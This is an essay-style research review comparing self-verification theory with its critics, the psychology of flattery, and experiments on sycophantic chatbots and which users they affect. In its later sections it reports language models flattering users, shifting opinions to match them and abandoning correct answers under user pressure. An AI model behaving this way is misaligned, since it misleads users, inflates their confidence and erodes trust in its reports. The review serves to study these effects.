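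Gregg supports the argument with two studies that asked people directly what they wanted. In the first, 179 participants, mostly female students, imagined hearing flattering statements about themselves and harsh ones, such as "As a person, I don't think much of you". Those with lower self-esteem found the criticism more plausible and the praise less so (correlations of about .4). But they also expected to like the criticism less than other participants did, and were less keen for it to be true (correlations of about .2). In the second study, 141 school pupils and parents imagined that someone called Chris had judged their looks or intelligence. Those with negative self-views again found criticism more plausible (correlations of about .5). Whatever their self-views, participants tended to want Chris's flattering judgments to be right and the critical ones to be wrong.

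Gregg concedes that the participants only imagined the feedback, and that he did not show that plausibility drives people's choices. The second study also had few participants with negative views of themselves, the people who matter most here. Only a quarter thought themselves unattractive, and even fewer thought themselves unintelligent.

### What Swann could reply

The best reply is that Gregg asked about the wrong wish. A man who thinks he writes badly can wish he wrote well and still want his friends not to overestimate him, because an overestimate will eventually lead to disappointment. Self-verification theory requires only the second wish, but Gregg measured the first by asking people whether they wanted an opinion to be *true*.

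The duckling example also assumes, without explaining why, that the duckling wants to discuss its appearance at all. Truth makes an opinion worth considering, but many true opinions interest no one. In the 1992 study that offered an unrelated experiment as a third option, students with symptoms of depression still preferred the critic. Gregg can explain why they avoided the admirer, whom they thought mistaken, but he needs another motive, perhaps curiosity, to explain why they didn't choose the other experiment. A second experiment in the same article is also hard for him to explain. After hearing generally flattering feedback, depressed people became more inclined to ask about their weaknesses, as if to restore the balance. If they had merely disbelieved the praise, it is not obvious why it would have changed what they asked for next.

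Gregg's strongest evidence may be about feelings. If people want confirmation, criticism should hurt less when it confirms a self-view, but he points out that several studies found no such difference. The pooled score of .13 for feelings suggests a small one. Blood pressure readings taken by Ayduk and colleagues also suggest a difference, although the same students said they felt better after praise. There is also some evidence that confirmation has its own benefit. *Self-esteem, epistemic needs, and responses to social feedback* (Hoplock, Stinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2010 experiment in which people with low self-esteem felt surer of who they were after meeting someone cold and aloof, while people with high self-esteem felt surer after meeting someone warm. Swann's theory says people seek something close to this sureness, but feeling surer after confirmation doesn't prove that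 they would seek it out.

*The Role of Predictions, Their Confirmation, and Reward in Maintaining the Self-Concept* proposes that confirming a prediction about oneself is rewarding in itself, even if the prediction is gloomy. Such a reward would provide a mechanism for Swann's motive. But the proposal is theoretical, and it has to explain why people so often report feeling worse just after their gloomy predictions are confirmed.

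### Later tests and a third explanation

Hoplock and colleagues' own experiments showed a milder pattern than the classic ones. After praise from a bogus personality test, people with low self-esteem were equally interested in more praise and in criticism. When they could ask for more praise about something they considered a strength, they did, and it made them feel better. The milder pattern fits the pooled results on feedback seeking, in which people with low self-esteem were also close to indifferent.

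Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Of 241 students in relationships, some imagined getting a surprisingly good mark and hearing their partner call them intelligent and hard-working, while the rest imagined the same compliment going to a stranger called Jamie. Hoplock and colleagues combined several ratings, including how deserved, sincere and meaningful the compliment would seem, into one score. The score was lower among students with low self-esteem only when the compliment was for them, so they weren't just cynical about compliments. But Gregg would expect the same result, because a compliment that seems false will also seem less meaningful.

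People with low self-esteem may also seek criticism because they feel they deserve it. In *Making Sense of Misfortune*, Callan, Kay and Dawtry (2014) argue that people like to think the world gives everyone what they deserve, so those who think badly of themselves come to feel that they deserve bad things, including criticism. In one experiment, people on a university campus played a game of pure chance for £3. Those who lost rated themselves lower and felt more deserving of bad outcomes than those who won. In later studies, people who recalled bad luck wanted others to see them less favourably. A sense of deserving bad outcomes also statistically accounted for part of the link between low self-esteem and choosing negative feedback during an ability test.

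The results on luck are especially a problem for self-verification theory, because the theory concerns firmly held self-views, and one afternoon of bad luck is very unlikely to create one. Still, people can want a less favourable opinion without wanting an unfavourable one. The explanations could also each apply to different people, or to one person at different times.

### Changing a person's mind about themselves

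The accounts differ most over what would happen if somebody tried to improve a person's negative self-view. If Swann is right, the improvement has a downside even when the person believes the positive feedback, because they lose a familiar guide to how others will treat them. Success should therefore unsettle some people, and Ashokkumar and Swann cite a 2005 study in which people with low self-esteem reported feeling anxious after succeeding. Both suggest agreeing with part of what the person believes before pointing out strengths, so that the person still feels understood.

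Gregg predicts no such harm. He argues that people with negative self-views lack only a good reason to believe praise, so believing it shouldn't cause an identity crisis. Once persuaded, they should enjoy praise like anyone else and lose interest in their critics. Callan and colleagues' account suggests that persuasion could still fail, since a writer might accept that his essay is good yet feel that he doesn't deserve the credit.

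Experiments that succeeded in changing people's self-views have not shown which explanation is right. In studies by Zunick and colleagues (2015), people with negative self-views wrote about *why* they had succeeded at something. Afterwards they rated their ability higher and kept trying after a later failure. Gregg could argue that the exercise gave them reasons to believe in their ability, and Swann that it made the success less threatening.

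A better test would make praise believable and see whether it still bothers people. An unpublished 1999 experiment by Pinel and Swann comes close. People with negative self-views were more anxious after praise when it came from a credible source, as Swann's theory predicts. Gregg answers that they may have been distressed to realise that they weren't entitled to believe it. That seems strained, because a credible source gives people more reason to believe praise, but a single unpublished experiment is weak evidence against his explanation.

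## How do people respond to flattery from other people and from machines?

People usually like whoever flatters them, even when they have good reason to doubt the flattery. In most of the experiments on self-views, the evaluator had nothing to gain by praising anyone, so participants who doubted the praise mainly doubted its accuracy. In everyday life, praise often comes from people who want something, which gives everyone a reason to doubt it, including those who think well of themselves. A chatbot doesn't seem to have anything to gain, so people might find its flattery easier to accept.

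### The ingratiator's dilemma

People flatter those who can give them something, such as a job or a good mark. But the more a flatterer depends on someone, the more obvious the motive becomes and the less believable the flattery. The psychologist Edward Jones described this as the flatterer's main difficulty in his 1964 book on ingratiation, and psychologists call it the ingratiator's dilemma. For example, an employee has the most reason to flatter her boss just before a pay review, which is also when the boss has the most reason to suspect her.

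Onlookers can judge ingratiation harshly. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) described people who were pleasant to their superiors and unpleasant to their subordinates, and participants judged them extremely dislikeable and slimy. Pleasant behaviour towards a superior made participants suspect an ulterior motive.

Jones also described ways a flatterer can hide his motive. He can acknowledge a weakness the other person already knows they have, then praise a quality they are unsure of. He can also disagree at first and agree later, so that the other person thinks they persuaded him. The first tactic resembles Swann's advice to agree with part of what people believe about themselves before pointing out their strengths, except that Jones's flatterer does it for his own benefit.

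Some flatterers avoid having to pretend by first finding reasons to like the other person. James Westphal and Guy Shani studied people who wanted a say in board appointments at another company and had upcoming meetings that might help them get it. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suspected that successful ingratiators believe what they say, because people easily spot a forced smile or a hesitant compliment.

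### How well flattery works

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled the research on how people respond to ingratiation. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance, and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. So flattery seems to make people like a colleague more than it raises their opinion of the colleague's work.

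*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online summary of career research, gives Gordon's results for separate tactics across 69 studies. Flattery had the largest effect of the main tactics, with a Cohen's d of 0.31, meaning a difference of 0.31 standard deviations between groups. Agreeing with the other person's opinions came next (0.23), and doing favours had very little effect (0.05). Even the effect of flattery is modest, since a random person who had been flattered would give a more favourable rating than a random person who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect.

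Gordon found that ingratiation worked less well when it was transparent, though people generally still appreciated it somewhat. Its effect also depended on whether the person judging the ingratiator was the target or an onlooker, and on whether the ingratiator was dealing with a superior, an equal or a subordinate. Flattery was the best tactic whatever the other person's rank, and its lead over the other tactics was largest with superiors. The dilemma would lead us to expect flattery to fail with superiors, because they have the most to give.

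Flattery had much worse results in real workplaces than in laboratories, and its average effect in workplaces was negative. One possible reason is that colleagues know each other well enough to notice unnatural behavior. A reader who checked Gordon's tables found that the setting no longer made a significant difference after adjusting for transparency, which fits this explanation. But field studies can't easily establish cause, since employees who are doing badly may flatter more. Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) later reviewed 23 studies and found a correlation of .23 between ingratiation and career success, so the negative average doesn't show that flattery fails at work.

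### Targets and onlookers

Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* explains why the dilemma often fails to stop flatterers. Onlookers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, but its targets are less suspicious. The flatterer may not be fully aware of being insincere, either. Both people come away feeling that they get on well, and neither has much reason to question the flattery.

Targets of flattery also have a motive to take it at face value that onlookers lack. Vonk's 2002 experiments support the view that targets judge flatterers kindly because they want to believe good things about themselves.

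People with negative self-views may want to believe praise but find that they can't. The *Crossfire* experiment suggests that they would still like the flatterer, since students who doubted themselves liked their admirer as much as confident students did. But that admirer had nothing to gain. Someone who already thinks a compliment is wrong might be quicker to look for a motive behind it, and then like the flatterer less.

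Falling for flattery can also damage a person's reputation. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found that leaders who rewarded their flatterers risked looking naive to others, based on seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 participants in all. Leaders therefore have some reason to be sceptical of praise, and colleagues who can help them judge it.

Chatbot users usually lack this check. Du and colleagues point out that conversations with AI are mostly one-to-one, so other people are rarely there to find the flattery ridiculous. If onlookers notice flattery better than its targets do, flattery is more likely to go unnoticed in these private conversations.

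### Flattery that people have already discounted

Flattery may affect even people who see through it. Chan and Sengupta (2010) studied advertisements in which a store flattered its customers. The store's motive was obvious, and participants discounted the compliments when they had thought about them. According to Scientific American, participants' immediate, automatic reaction to the store (their implicit attitude) was more favourable than their considered opinion (their explicit attitude). The implicit attitude also better predicted how likely they said they were to shop at the store or join its club.

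The study's abstract, quoted in *Does insincere flattery actually work?* (2010), describes the two attitudes as coexisting. This adds to Ashokkumar and Swann's account, in which people first enjoy praise and then doubt it. The doubt may change what they would say about the flatterer without removing the good impression. But participants only predicted their own behaviour, and people often don't do what they say they will.

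A study of tipping measured behaviour directly. Two waitresses at restaurants in northern Utah complimented some customers on their choice of dish and not others. Across 94 parties of two, tips averaged about 19% with compliments and 16% without. Diners know that waitresses depend on tips, so Jones's dilemma should apply strongly. But the compliments were small and easy to believe. The waitresses also collected the data, so they may have been friendlier in other ways to the tables they complimented.

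### Early experiments with flattering computers

Researchers tested flattery from computers long before modern chatbots existed. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published an experiment in which 41 people played a guessing game with a computer and received feedback on their contributions. The computer praised two groups. One believed the praise reflected their contributions, while the other had been told it was unrelated to them. A third group received neutral feedback.

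The people who knew the praise was meaningless reacted much like those who thought they had earned it. Compared with the third group, they felt better, thought they had done better and had a higher opinion of the computer. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between deserved and meaningless praise. Still, the results suggest that people can enjoy praise without believing that anyone or anything has judged their work.

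Johnson, Gardner and Wiles later found that this did not apply to everyone. In their 2004 study, only participants with a lot of computer experience reacted to a computer's flattery as people react to flattery from humans, according to *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2015). This may seem surprising, since experienced users should know better than anyone that a program can print a compliment without assessing anything. Perhaps they were comfortable enough with computers to respond without thinking. The result gives reason to doubt that familiarity with a technology protects people from its flattery, although findings about computer experience in 2004 may not apply to experience with chatbots.

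Lee also found that people formed better overall impressions of a computer that flattered them and thought it performed better. A common explanation is that people respond socially out of habit to anything that uses language, including computers. If so, a person's thinking style should matter, because people who stop to analyse a compliment should be harder to flatter. But Johnson and colleagues' result shows that knowing more about computers is different from thinking more carefully about their messages.

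Qu and colleagues tested a less direct kind of praise. They put 26 university students in a virtual English class, where simulated classmates whispered positive or negative remarks while each student answered questions. The remarks affected the students' confidence in their own ability and their opinion of the virtual teacher, who had stayed neutral. This happened even though the simulated classmates could not have gained anything from the students or meant anything by their remarks.

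People still distinguish between sincere and insincere praise from a machine. In the 2023 experiment *Sincere praise and flattery*, an on-screen face gave participants sincere praise or flattery. Sincere praise made them happier and made them like the face more than flattery did, but flattery still produced higher ratings than the control condition on both measures. The more people generally sought praise, the less their liking for the face depended on whether the praise was sincere. The happiness ratings showed no such link. The reported statistics imply only about 31 participants, so this difference between people needs to be tested in a larger sample.

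### Compliments and changes of opinion

Early flattering computers mostly delivered compliments that researchers had written in advance. Language models can also change their opinions to match the user's, with or without compliments. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested compliments and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars for about six minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed every version to open with a balanced overview and then ask for the participant's opinion. Some versions then argued only for the participant's side, while others kept giving both sides. In each group, some versions gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and others stayed neutral and professional.

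Participants then rated how artificial and insincere the chatbot seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please them. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, reversed so that higher numbers mean the chatbot seemed more authentic.

| | Kept giving both sides | Took the participant's side |
|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary** | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| **Neutral** | 3.71 | 4.09 |

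When the chatbot took the participant's side, it seemed less authentic if it was complimentary but more authentic if it was neutral. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. Sun and Wang therefore worry that agreement in a neutral tone could lead people to trust a model more than they should. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that changes of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect. This result fits Jones's view that a flatterer's agreement works best when it seems to follow a real change of mind.

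The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The contrast between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but Sun and Wang's standard errors suggest that neither row's difference is reliable by itself. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbot as only slightly warmer and more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81 out of 7), so the flattery can't have been very obvious to most of them.

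The bottom row also has a less worrying explanation. The neutral chatbot kept giving both sides whatever people told it, which may have seemed scripted, while the one that took their side at least responded to what they had said. People may have noticed that it changed its position and still rated it more highly for responding to them. The authenticity ratings can't separate these explanations, because someone could notice the change and still consider it sincere.

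### When validation becomes excessive

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested larger differences in tone. They used a language model to write five replies to people describing a conflict at work or in their personal lives. The replies were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". The affirmative reply was polite and mildly supportive, while the hyper-sycophantic one was effusive and glorified the user's point of view. About 1,000 people rated the replies.

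Participants thought the replies became more sycophantic at each level, with an especially large jump from affirmative to sycophantic. Trust in the AI and ratings of its competence rose from the critical reply to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell when the praise became excessive. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. In conflicts about personal relationships, the hyper-sycophantic reply seemed warmer than the sycophantic one, perhaps because people with hurt feelings want somebody on their side.

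However, the level of validation affected how sycophantic the replies seemed to participants much more than it affected their trust. Based on the published test statistics, it accounts for roughly 25% of the variation in perceived sycophancy, after allowing for differences between participants, but less than 3% of the variation in trust. Recognising that an AI is being sycophantic may therefore do little to reduce people's trust in it.

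Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no such fall in trust when people talked to a chatbot themselves. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the baseline had no special instructions. The "soft" sycophantic version could still offer gentle criticism, while the "hard" one had to agree with users even when the facts contradicted them. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy issues, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

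The table compares their ratings with the versions' accuracy in a separate test where a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The ratings show how many points higher each version scored than the objective one on a five-point scale.

| | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
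| **Baseline** | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| **Soft sycophantic** | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| **Hard sycophantic** | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users liked the objective version least, and they also trusted it less than the baseline. But making the model more sycophantic than the baseline didn't make users like it more. The baseline was already quite sycophantic, so the extra agreement may have added little. Users also didn't rate the hard version significantly lower, even though it gave up nearly all its correct answers in the other test.

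This doesn't mean that users knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the policy discussions had no correct answers and the accuracy scores come from different conversations. The objective version may also have disagreed in a colder tone, which the researchers didn't control separately. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, and they may dislike feeling less sure of themselves whatever the tone.

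In a second study, 198 people used the versions to improve emails they had written. The objective version led people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the finished emails were no better. Any harm the sycophantic versions did to people's writing was too small to detect on such an easy task.

The two papers agree that people prefer some support to blunt criticism. They disagree about excessive support, and the difference between targets and onlookers may explain why. Yu and Rau's participants read about somebody else's conflict and imagined asking an AI about it, so they were in some ways onlookers. Naveed and Fain's participants heard agreement with opinions they held. Yu and Rau also seem to have shown each person replies from all five levels, which makes exaggeration easy to spot, whereas someone who sees only effusive replies has nothing to compare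 them with. A chatbot that agrees about the four-day week is also much less embarrassing than one that glorifies the user, so the strongest flattery in the two experiments may not have been equally strong.

### Does a machine escape the dilemma?

Jones's dilemma depends on the flatterer's motive. A chatbot isn't seeking a pay rise and, as Du and colleagues note, has no social status to improve. If people doubt flattery because the flatterer stands to gain, they should doubt a chatbot's flattery less. This is consistent with the early computer experiments, in which people enjoyed praise from a machine that could gain nothing from them, and with the finding that users rated strongly sycophantic chatbots as highly as the baseline.

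People seem ready to attribute motives to a machine. Participants in Yu and Rau's study rated how much the AI seemed to be siding with them "just to please me", and the overall score that included this item rose steadily as the validation increased. Sun and Wang's participants found the chatbot least authentic when it combined compliments with a change of opinion. People could respond in these ways without believing that a chatbot has wishes of its own. They may be thinking of the company behind it, which benefits if they keep coming back. In that case a flattering chatbot resembles the flattering store in Chan and Sengupta's work, and people might discount its praise while keeping a good impression of the chatbot.

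No experiment described here varied the machine's apparent motive while keeping its words the same, so the idea that chatbots benefit from seeming disinterested is plausible but unproven. A direct test would give two groups identical praise from a chatbot and tell only one group that the company earns more when users return. If chatbots escape the dilemma because they seem to have no motive, that group should find the praise less convincing.

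Even a flatterer with no motive can lack credibility, because praise is informative only if good work gets it much more often than bad work. Suppose half of all essays are good. If a teacher praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, an essay she praises has an 80% chance of being good. If a chatbot praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, an essay it praises has only a 51% chance of being good, so the writer learns almost nothing. The essay writer who decides that the chatbot praises everybody can discount its praise for this reason, without suspecting it of a motive.

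Naveed and Fain's tests suggest that he would have a point. They compared the model's feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without an added remark from the user. When one version of the feedback was more positive than the other, the baseline model's more positive version was the one with the remark 79.5% of the time if users said they had written the piece, 94.7% if they said they really liked it, and 2.2% if they said they really disliked it. In that last case, the remark nearly always made the feedback less favourable. The users in this test didn't say that they disliked their own work, but if the pattern holds there too, a writer who tells a chatbot that his essay is bad should be as wary of its criticism as of its praise.

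## Which users has sycophantic AI been found to affect most?

Researchers have not yet found a type of user whom sycophantic AI reliably affects more than others. The largest experiments found effects on ordinary adults, and the traits they measured made little detectable difference. But most of these experiments were only large enough to detect the average effect of sycophancy, and could easily have missed moderate differences between users. None of these researchers reported testing whether the effect depends on self-esteem or self-view, the traits about which psychologists make the clearest predictions.

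### Taking the user's side in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In one dispute, someone announces their wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after their sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all four. Some participants read an AI-written reply that agreed with this verdict, and others read a sycophantic reply that took the person's side. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's conduct as either reasonable or unreasonable.

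The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the other version. Willingness to repair covers apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour.

| | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined conflict, first experiment** | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| **Imagined conflict, second experiment** | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
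| **Own conflict, live chat** | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more and thought it was better, but it swayed them no more than it swayed participants who thought an AI had written it. Distrust of AI may therefore give people little protection against sycophancy.

The study compared a sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of the user, so its figures combine the effect of approval with the effect of criticism. A person swayed mainly by criticism could therefore look as susceptible to sycophancy as one swayed mainly by approval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

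### The traits that researchers tested

According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which covers the first and third experiments, participants reported their age, gender, race, use of AI and attitudes to it. They also completed a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. The questionnaires did not measure self-esteem. The closest trait they measured was neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, since people who score high on it usually have lower self-esteem. In the first experiment, more neurotic participants felt less in the right and more willing to make amends, whichever reply they read, but there was no sign that neuroticism changed the effect of sycophancy.

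The average effects barely changed when the researchers adjusted for all these traits, and they concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. That conclusion is too strong, because the average would be the same if half the participants were affected twice as much and the rest weren't affected at all.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether each trait changed the effect of sycophancy. Judging from their statistical corrections, they ran about 260 such tests across two experiments and six outcomes. If none of the traits mattered, about 13 tests should have reached the usual threshold (p < 0.05) by chance, and 12 did. Only one remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. No trait significantly changed how sycophancy affected people's trust in the AI, their opinion of its replies or their wish to use it again.

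Only one result survived the correction. In the first experiment, the sycophantic reply did more to convince people that they were in the right if they had a positive attitude to AI. It also seemed to reduce their willingness to repair the conflict more, by an extra 0.21 points for each unit on the attitude scale. In the live chat, the figure was 0.20. Neither repair result survived the correction on its own, but they came from separate samples, and their average is almost four standard errors from zero, which would be unlikely by chance even among 260 tests.

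However, participants reported their attitudes toward AI at the end, after the AI had given its verdict. People who found the reply convincing might have come to think better of AI, whether a sycophantic reply had made them feel more in the right or a critical one had made them feel less so. This would produce the same statistical pattern even if people's earlier attitudes had no effect on how they responded.

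In the second experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, but this result has a similar problem because they formed that opinion after reading the advice. To show that enthusiasm for AI makes people susceptible, researchers would have to measure it before the conversation.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated use in five preregistered studies with 3,075 Americans. The studies mainly compared a sycophantic AI, which agreed with users' views and reasoning, with a neutral one that gave several perspectives. Because the neutral AI did not criticise anyone, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of agreement than a comparison with a critical AI would.

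In the longest study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. The sycophantic AI made people feel more understood, and this feeling grew over time even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, these users were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

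In this study, the strength of people's social ties, their agreeableness and their prior trust in AI advice made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. In a shorter study, people who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. How close they were to that person made no significant difference.

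The result on prior trust gives some reason to doubt that enthusiasm for AI makes people susceptible, since people held this trust before the conversations. But trust in AI advice is only one part of attitudes to AI, and the study was unlikely to detect a moderate difference.

### How many people it takes to find a difference

Finding a difference between two kinds of user takes far more people than finding an average effect. Suppose sycophancy changes an outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction in the three-week study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need

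N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 785 people,

with half of them using each version of the AI. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Now suppose the effect is 0.25 standard deviations among people with low self-esteem and 0.15 among people with high self-esteem. The average is still 0.2, but the difference between the groups is only 0.1. If the groups are equal in size, detecting that difference takes

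N = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 12,560 people.

This is 16 times as many. Halving the size of the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The number quadruples again because researchers have to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample and then subtract one uncertain estimate from the other. Using exact self-esteem scores instead of dividing people into two groups would reduce the number to about 8,000. A rarer trait would increase it. If only one participant in ten had depression, for example, researchers would need about 35,000 people to detect the same difference.

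The sycophantic and neutral groups in the three-week study had about 680 people between them, if all four groups were the same size. By this calculation, the study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. Even if a trait completely determined who was affected, with an effect of 0.4 in half the sample and none in the other half, a study of this size would miss the difference about a quarter of the time. Measuring some outcomes every week may have improved these chances, but probably not by enough to make the null results reassuring.

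Cheng and colleagues had a better chance of detecting differences between users in how much sycophancy made them feel they were in the right, because this effect was so large. If a trait had made half of the people in the live chat twice as easily swayed as the other half, the experiment would have detected this about 85% of the time, or about half the time after a strict correction for the number of tests. It would have detected the same twofold difference in willingness to repair the conflict less than a quarter of the time, even without the correction. So the traits they measured are unlikely to make a very large difference to how far AI convinces people that they are right, but smaller differences remain quite possible.

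The participants were also volunteers from an online research panel, and the researchers chose minor conflicts to avoid distressing them. People with severe depression or a very negative self-view were probably rare among them and may respond differently.

### The people who chose another AI

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels and choose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They were especially likely to say that it "understood me best" and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

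The published test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging versions, so at least one person in five preferred an AI that questioned their views to one that supported them. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. The subject of the conversation did not significantly affect people's choices.

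The study doesn't show that these people had negative self-views. Some may instead have wanted a second opinion on a difficult decision, or been confident enough to enjoy an argument. Each conversation was also only three turns long, so some might have chosen differently on another day.

The choice of the sycophantic AI is just as hard to interpret. The AI supported whatever views people expressed, which for some could have included a low opinion of themselves. If someone said that he always ruins his friendships, an AI that agreed might well have seemed to understand him. In the think-aloud study of the 1990s, people with negative self-views gave a similar reason for choosing their critics. People could therefore have chosen the sycophantic AI because they wanted praise or because they wanted their self-view confirmed, and we can't tell which from the proportion who chose it.

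A better test would measure people's self-views before they tried the three versions. It would also test an AI that praises users separately from one that agrees with their self-criticism. If self-verification affects choices between AI models as it affects choices between people, users with negative self-views should choose the praising AI less often than other users do, and the agreeing AI more often.

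### Overconfidence and inexperience

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political subjects, such as gun control and abortion, with chatbots that either validated or challenged their opinions. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on several desirable traits.

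These are average effects, so they don't show that people who are already overconfident are more susceptible. But they suggest that a conversation with AI can change how people see themselves, which makes susceptible users harder to identify. If researchers measured self-view only after the conversation, they might mistake an effect of flattery for a cause of susceptibility to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no such rise in self-ratings after three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI rated themselves against the average person much as users of the neutral AI did (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.26). The rise may be brief, or people may find it more flattering to have their political opinions confirmed than to get support for a decision about their sleep. The two teams also used different comparisons, which could explain some of the difference in results.

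The third political experiment separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. One-sided facts had the largest effect on how extreme and certain people's opinions became, while validation had the largest effect on how much they enjoyed the conversation. The people who most enjoy a sycophantic AI may therefore not be the ones whose beliefs it changes most. For example, selective facts might easily mislead someone who knows little about a subject, even if she cares little for compliments.

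Some evidence suggests that sycophancy can harm inexperienced users. Naveed and Fain describe a 2026 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions during a technical task. The title of Bo's paper identifies these people as novices. Novices are plausibly more at risk than experts, because experts are more likely to notice when the AI has accepted a mistake, but showing this would require comparing the two groups on the same task.

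Expertise and careful reasoning may not be enough to protect users, either. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of an ideally rational user, who updates their beliefs correctly on new evidence. Even this user could grow increasingly confident in a false idea if the AI kept confirming it. The model contains no data about real people, but it shows that sycophancy can mislead someone who isn't gullible.

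### Different people may respond to different kinds of sycophancy

Most of these experiments varied several kinds of sycophancy at once, which could hide differences between users. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read a conversation between a chatbot and another user and rate the chatbot. In their second and third studies, the ratings separated into three parts: uncritical agreement, excitement, and obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please).

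Readers trusted chatbots less if they found them obsequious (correlations of −.26 and −.34 in the two studies) and more if they found them excited (.24 and .25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. An AI that flatters people enthusiastically might therefore gain trust for its enthusiasm but lose it for its flattery. Someone who dislikes flattery but enjoys enthusiasm could give it the same rating as someone who cares about neither.

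The study also reports links between sycophancy and the chatbot's personality as readers perceived it, but Rehani and colleagues leave the personality of the person being flattered to future research. The readers also weren't the ones being flattered, and the flattery might have bothered them less if they had been.

Experiments that combine praise with agreement could hide the effect of low self-esteem in the same way. Users with low self-esteem might respond well to one and badly to the other, so researchers would see little difference between them and other users.

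### What users think about who is vulnerable

Users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT thought that people who were isolated, had mental health problems or lacked support from others were the most likely to become dependent on the AI's validation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) report this in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They read a selection closely and used word lists to estimate how common different themes were in the rest.

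People in similar situations also reported benefits. According to Noshin and colleagues, those who valued the validation often had low self-esteem, past trauma or little social support. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or criticise themselves less. Positive feelings about sycophancy appeared in roughly 10% of the discussions and negative feelings in roughly 9%.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people with low self-esteem reject praise. People can enjoy praise that they doubt, and these users chose to write about their experiences, so those who found the praise unconvincing and stopped using ChatGPT may never have posted. The kind of praise may also matter. One user who worked in mental health said ChatGPT's strength was that it went beyond calling people wonderful and recognised how hard it had been for them to get this far. Someone with a low opinion of themselves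 could accept that without changing their mind about their abilities.

Another user's account shows that flattery can do harm after the person stops believing it. ChatGPT's praise had convinced this user that a project would succeed. When they learned that the chatbot tended to please everyone, they lost all motivation and abandoned the project.

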